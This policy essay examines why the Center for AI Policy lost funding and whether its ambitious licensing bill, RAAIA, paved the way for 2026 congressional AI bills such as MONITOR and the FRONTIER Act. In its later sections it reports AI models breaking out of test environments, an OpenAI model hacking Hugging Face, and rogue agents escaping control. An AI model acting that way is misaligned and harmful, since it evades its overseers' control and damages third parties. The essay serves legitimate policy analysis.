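No funder is on record as objecting to RAAIA. The Long-Term Future Fund turned CAIP down before the formal launch, and one of its managers worried that CAIP might become too accommodating, the opposite of what critics in Washington disliked. If the bill influenced any funder, it was most plausibly Open Philanthropy, which had doubts about political skill and may have been thinking of the bill's launch without a sponsor. The remark about "DC people" suggests that CAIP had detractors in Washington, but they could equally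 have been congressional aides or other advocates, and nobody has said what they objected to.

An ambitious bill may also have counted against CAIP in a donor's calculations. Green-Lowe said that one major donor tried to estimate how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He thought CAIP should do well on this measure because its laws, though less likely to pass, would do much more good. If a modest bill has a one-in-ten chance of passing, a bill that would do a hundred times as much good is an equally good bet at one in a thousand, but a far worse one at one in a hundred thousand. Nobody could tell a donor which of those last two odds was closer to the truth for RAAIA. So the bill's ambition could have reduced CAIP's funding without hurting its standing in Congress.

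The former employee put much of the blame on CAIP itself. It had hired too quickly, which left people in unsuitable jobs and the team short of technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. Green-Lowe's appeal supports some of this. CAIP began with four volunteers who had no political experience, and much of that team quit soon after the first professionals arrived.

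One co-founder, Thomas Larsen, left in spring 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived. Green-Lowe came to believe that funders had given Larsen's departure far too much weight.

In Green-Lowe's view, the main AI safety funders have staff who come mostly from research, and they judge applications without written scoring criteria. The former employee estimated, with a wide margin of error, that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy. By this account, funders set a high bar because they fear that advocacy could backfire or crowd out better groups. CAIP's status as a 501(c)(4) organisation let it lobby freely but made fundraising even harder, because donations to it were not tax-deductible.

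Readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested other causes. One, who works in government relations, thought press coverage, including Politico's, that tied safety groups to their funders might have made high-profile donors nervous. Another suspected that funders with stakes in AI companies were reluctant to slow those companies down, but noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped fund CAIP.

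A more sceptical reader said that when every major funder turns down a prominent group, they often know something they won't say in public, such as that the group has offended people or taken attention its allies needed. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted such a criticism, but nobody had given him one. He also warned that closing would damage CAIP's relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. If safety advocates did lose access after mid-2025, CAIP's loss of funding could be part of the cause.

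The former employee wrote that nobody consulted about the closure had argued that CAIP did more harm than good. This deserves some weight, because the same people were willing to criticise CAIP's hiring and persuaded the former employee that CAIP's mistakes had mattered more than they first seemed to. But those consulted apparently came from the safety movement and its funders, and the account mentions no interviews with congressional aides or with opponents such as Chilson. Some funders already worried that advocacy can do lasting damage, but few people who thought CAIP had done such damage would say so to a former employee.

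## Do ambitious proposals widen what Congress will consider?

On December 3, 2026, about a year and a half after CAIP ran out of money, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a bill built around the group's central idea. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The bill counts as a success for ambitious proposals only if the earlier ones helped bring it about.

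### Why ask for so much?

The most familiar defence is that a demand for a large change makes a smaller one look moderate. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argued in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023) that outside campaigners could widen the range of acceptable policy while insiders negotiated within it. For this to work, lawmakers have to see the insiders as a separate and more reasonable group. Chilson tried to prevent that when he blamed RAAIA and California's SB 1047 on the same radical faction.

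A finished bill may also become useful later, when events change minds. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, is the standard account of this idea. It drew on 247 interviews with people working on federal health and transport policy, including congressional staff. Kingdon found that advocates often develop solutions for years before anyone wants them, then attach them to a problem when a crisis or an election opens a "policy window". Meanwhile, specialists get used to an idea by hearing it repeatedly. If RAAIA helped in this way, there might be evidence of it, such as later bills that share its wording or a drafter who remembers using it.

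Defenders also say that candour builds trust. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argued that people take the danger more seriously when advocates describe it plainly and without embarrassment. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by the campaign group ControlAI, drew similar lessons from the group's meetings with British parliamentarians. But an advocate could speak frankly about extinction and then ask only for audits, so candour alone doesn't justify a bill like RAAIA.

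Others in the field prefer smaller requests. Anthropic's Jack Clark, an early critic of licensing, wrote in his newsletter in 2024 that in policy "a little goes a long way". He would rather promote a couple of ideas that make sense in any future than bet on rules designed for one particular future. Anton Leicht warned in *Don't Build an AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular movement could damage the standing of the experts it meant to help.

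A weak bill carries risks too. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill could slam the policy window shut and prevent stronger rules later. Chilson had used the same image to criticize RAAIA as too strong.

### What Overton meant

Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, devised the Overton window in the 1990s to explain what think tanks are for. He ordered the possible policies on an issue, such as schooling, by how much government control each involved. At any given time, only part of that range is politically safe, and politicians who want to be re-elected stay within it. The safe part moves when the public's beliefs change, and politicians mostly follow. Other people later came up with the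 advice to demand something unthinkable so that something merely radical will seem sensible.

Overton's own account implies that taking a bill to congressional offices is an odd way to move the window, because those offices are trying to find out where it is. Persuading voters and the experts they trust should do more to move it, but CAIP put most of its effort into the offices.

### Research on radical flanks

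A movement's extreme wing can help or hurt its moderates, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this effect in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group from the same movement, and the researchers varied how radical the other group was. The moderates gained support when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction, because they looked less radical by comparison. A radical agenda did not produce this gain.

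This counts against the contrast argument, because CAIP pursued its ambitious agenda through meetings, briefings and comments on drafts, which are very conventional tactics.

A real protest had a similar effect to the one found in the experiments. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support and identify with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, more than they had before. The researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the protest, so something else might explain part of the link. The protest was also disruptive, which again makes it a poor match for CAIP.

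Negotiation research is closer to what CAIP did. Robert Cialdini and colleagues, in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975), asked students to chaperone young offenders on a day trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. Among students who had first refused a request to volunteer weekly for two years, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. So asking for RAAIA first might have improved CAIP's own chances of winning a modest amendment, but the experiments give little reason to expect a benefit for other safety groups.

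None of these participants were legislators. For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian legislators different versions of a television report about a demonstration. The legislators responded most to the size of the protest and to whether the protesters agreed with one another. Public disagreement between radicals and moderates may therefore hurt a movement in a legislature in ways that can't be seen in surveys of the public.

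Lobbying differs from protest in other ways. A voter may never hear of the moderate group again, whereas a congressional aide meets the same few advocates repeatedly and remembers which ones wasted their time. Aides can also read the bills, which should help them tell one group's position from another's. These differences could strengthen the effect or reverse it, so the protest studies are very weak evidence either way.

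### From voluntary standards to blocking models

The bills of 2025 and 2026 provide a more direct test. Biometric Update reported that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025 would require government testing of the most powerful models before they reached the market. The bill was ambitious, and it came after CAIP had closed. But both senators had backed licensing in 2023, before RAAIA existed, so their bill is poor evidence that RAAIA won anyone over.

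The next big proposal was less strict. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. According to Axios, it would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, $100 million a year and the job of writing voluntary standards. Large developers would have had to plan for risks before releasing new models and to report serious incidents.

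The draft is also a small test of the contrast argument, because a far larger demand was public that week. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a plan for the federal government to take a 50% stake in major AI companies. Trahan presented her draft as the balanced option, but Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described opposition from both sides. Unions, civil liberties groups and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft overrode state laws, while the House Republican leader preferred to wait for another committee's bill. A House Democratic commission led by Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Sanders, meanwhile, found President Trump open to the idea of government stakes. The state-law clause would have drawn objections with or without Sanders's plan, but the plan did not visibly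 help Trahan's compromise.

Two firmer bills appeared on July 23. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for companies that refused. Lieu had wanted to see a specific harm before legislating, and one had occurred the previous week, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

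Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act the same day. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend a model, even one it used only internally (LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*). The bill would also license the outside organisations that check developers' work. Obernolte, who had opposed licences in 2024, could still say he was not licensing the models themselves, but he now supported letting the government suspend them.

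By September, senators were negotiating over a duty of care, which would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) based its account on a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) added that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

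By early December there were three stronger bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not formally joined; the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy; and MONITOR. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

### MONITOR beside RAAIA

Schiff's bill uses the same basic mechanism as RAAIA but applies it at fewer points. SAFE AI has no general permit requirement, but it is stricter in some other ways.

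| Provision | RAAIA (2024) | MONITOR (2026) | SAFE AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New agency | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Approval | Permits for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment | Approval before release | Models must meet federal safety standards before deployment |
| Testing | Developers test; officials decide with help from private evaluators | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
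| Power to stop models | Suspended permits, seized weights or a general moratorium | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce Secretary can block releases and issue emergency halting orders |

MONITOR differs from RAAIA mainly in timing, since RAAIA would have required permits before training. Its use of outside verifiers is closer to CAIP's 2025 redraft, which relied on private auditors. MONITOR also puts the regulator inside an existing department, which avoids what a political acquaintance of Mowshowitz considered RAAIA's main mistake.

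These similarities are weak evidence of borrowing, because outside checks had become a common idea by 2026. In September Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and the White House gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

SAFE AI goes beyond RAAIA in one important way. Hashim and colleagues reported that it would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop frontier models. Computing power is one such input, so CAISI could perhaps cap it for the whole industry, which RAAIA never did. The bill would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

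### What moved Congress

The sponsors themselves point to recent events. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she supported the June draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was announced that April. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders in September that incidents of rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat. When the SAFE AI sponsors published their outline in November, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies were writing their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments".

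Obernolte and Trahan went from voluntary standards to emergency orders in seven weeks, too quickly for any model bill from 2024 to explain the change. The Hugging Face attack probably explains only part of it, since it became public about a week before they introduced the new text. They had also spent those weeks hearing complaints about the draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill. Advocacy evidently mattered at that stage, but it concerned a bill that members had already written.

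For MONITOR in particular, the Trump administration may matter more than any advocate. In an executive order of June 2, the administration disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to suspend them for all users until the department relented. The Center for American Progress counted this among the steps that together amounted to a licensing regime. In August Schiff and four other Democratic senators asked what standards the administration used to restrict models, in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) shows that the senators wanted clear rules but still expected the government to act quickly when real risks arose. Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR would in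 effect formalise what the administration was already doing. A licensing law looks much less radical when the executive branch can already take a model off the market with little explanation.

Public opinion and the election pushed in the same direction. Roll Call attributed the Democrats' burst of proposals in June to public anxiety about jobs, communities and the environment, concerns different from the catastrophe that CAIP warned about. In November the Democrats won control of the next Congress, and by the 20th their senators were debating how to set up AI guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Schiff's bill will expire with the current Congress in January, so for now it mainly shows what he wants the next one to do.

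AI companies' own employees had a clearer influence than CAIP. In July, more than 1,300 of them, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presented the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. That bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems are carrying out AI research themselves. A large request did lead to a more modest bill in this case, but the request came from people who ran and staffed the industry that the bill concerned.

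No sponsor or aide appears to have publicly credited RAAIA with any of these bills, or blamed it for delaying them. Schiff comes closest to crediting earlier advocacy, though only in general terms. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers, and had heard about the existential threat "for years". He called the recent loss of control over AI agents "science fiction come to life", almost the same phrase Foushee used to dismiss the subject in 2023. His account fits Kingdon's description of an idea becoming familiar long before it becomes urgent. But many people were giving such warnings, and Schiff doesn't say that any of them showed him a bill.

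Resistance remains strong. In September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation. None of these bills has become law. Still, a senator probably wouldn't have put licensing at the centre of his main AI safety bill if RAAIA had permanently discredited the idea. This doesn't show that RAAIA helped, because stronger models, the hacking incidents and the administration's own controls could have led to MONITOR without it. It also doesn't rule out harm in 2024, since offices that became less receptive to safety advocates that spring could have become more receptive again once AI agents started breaking into companies.
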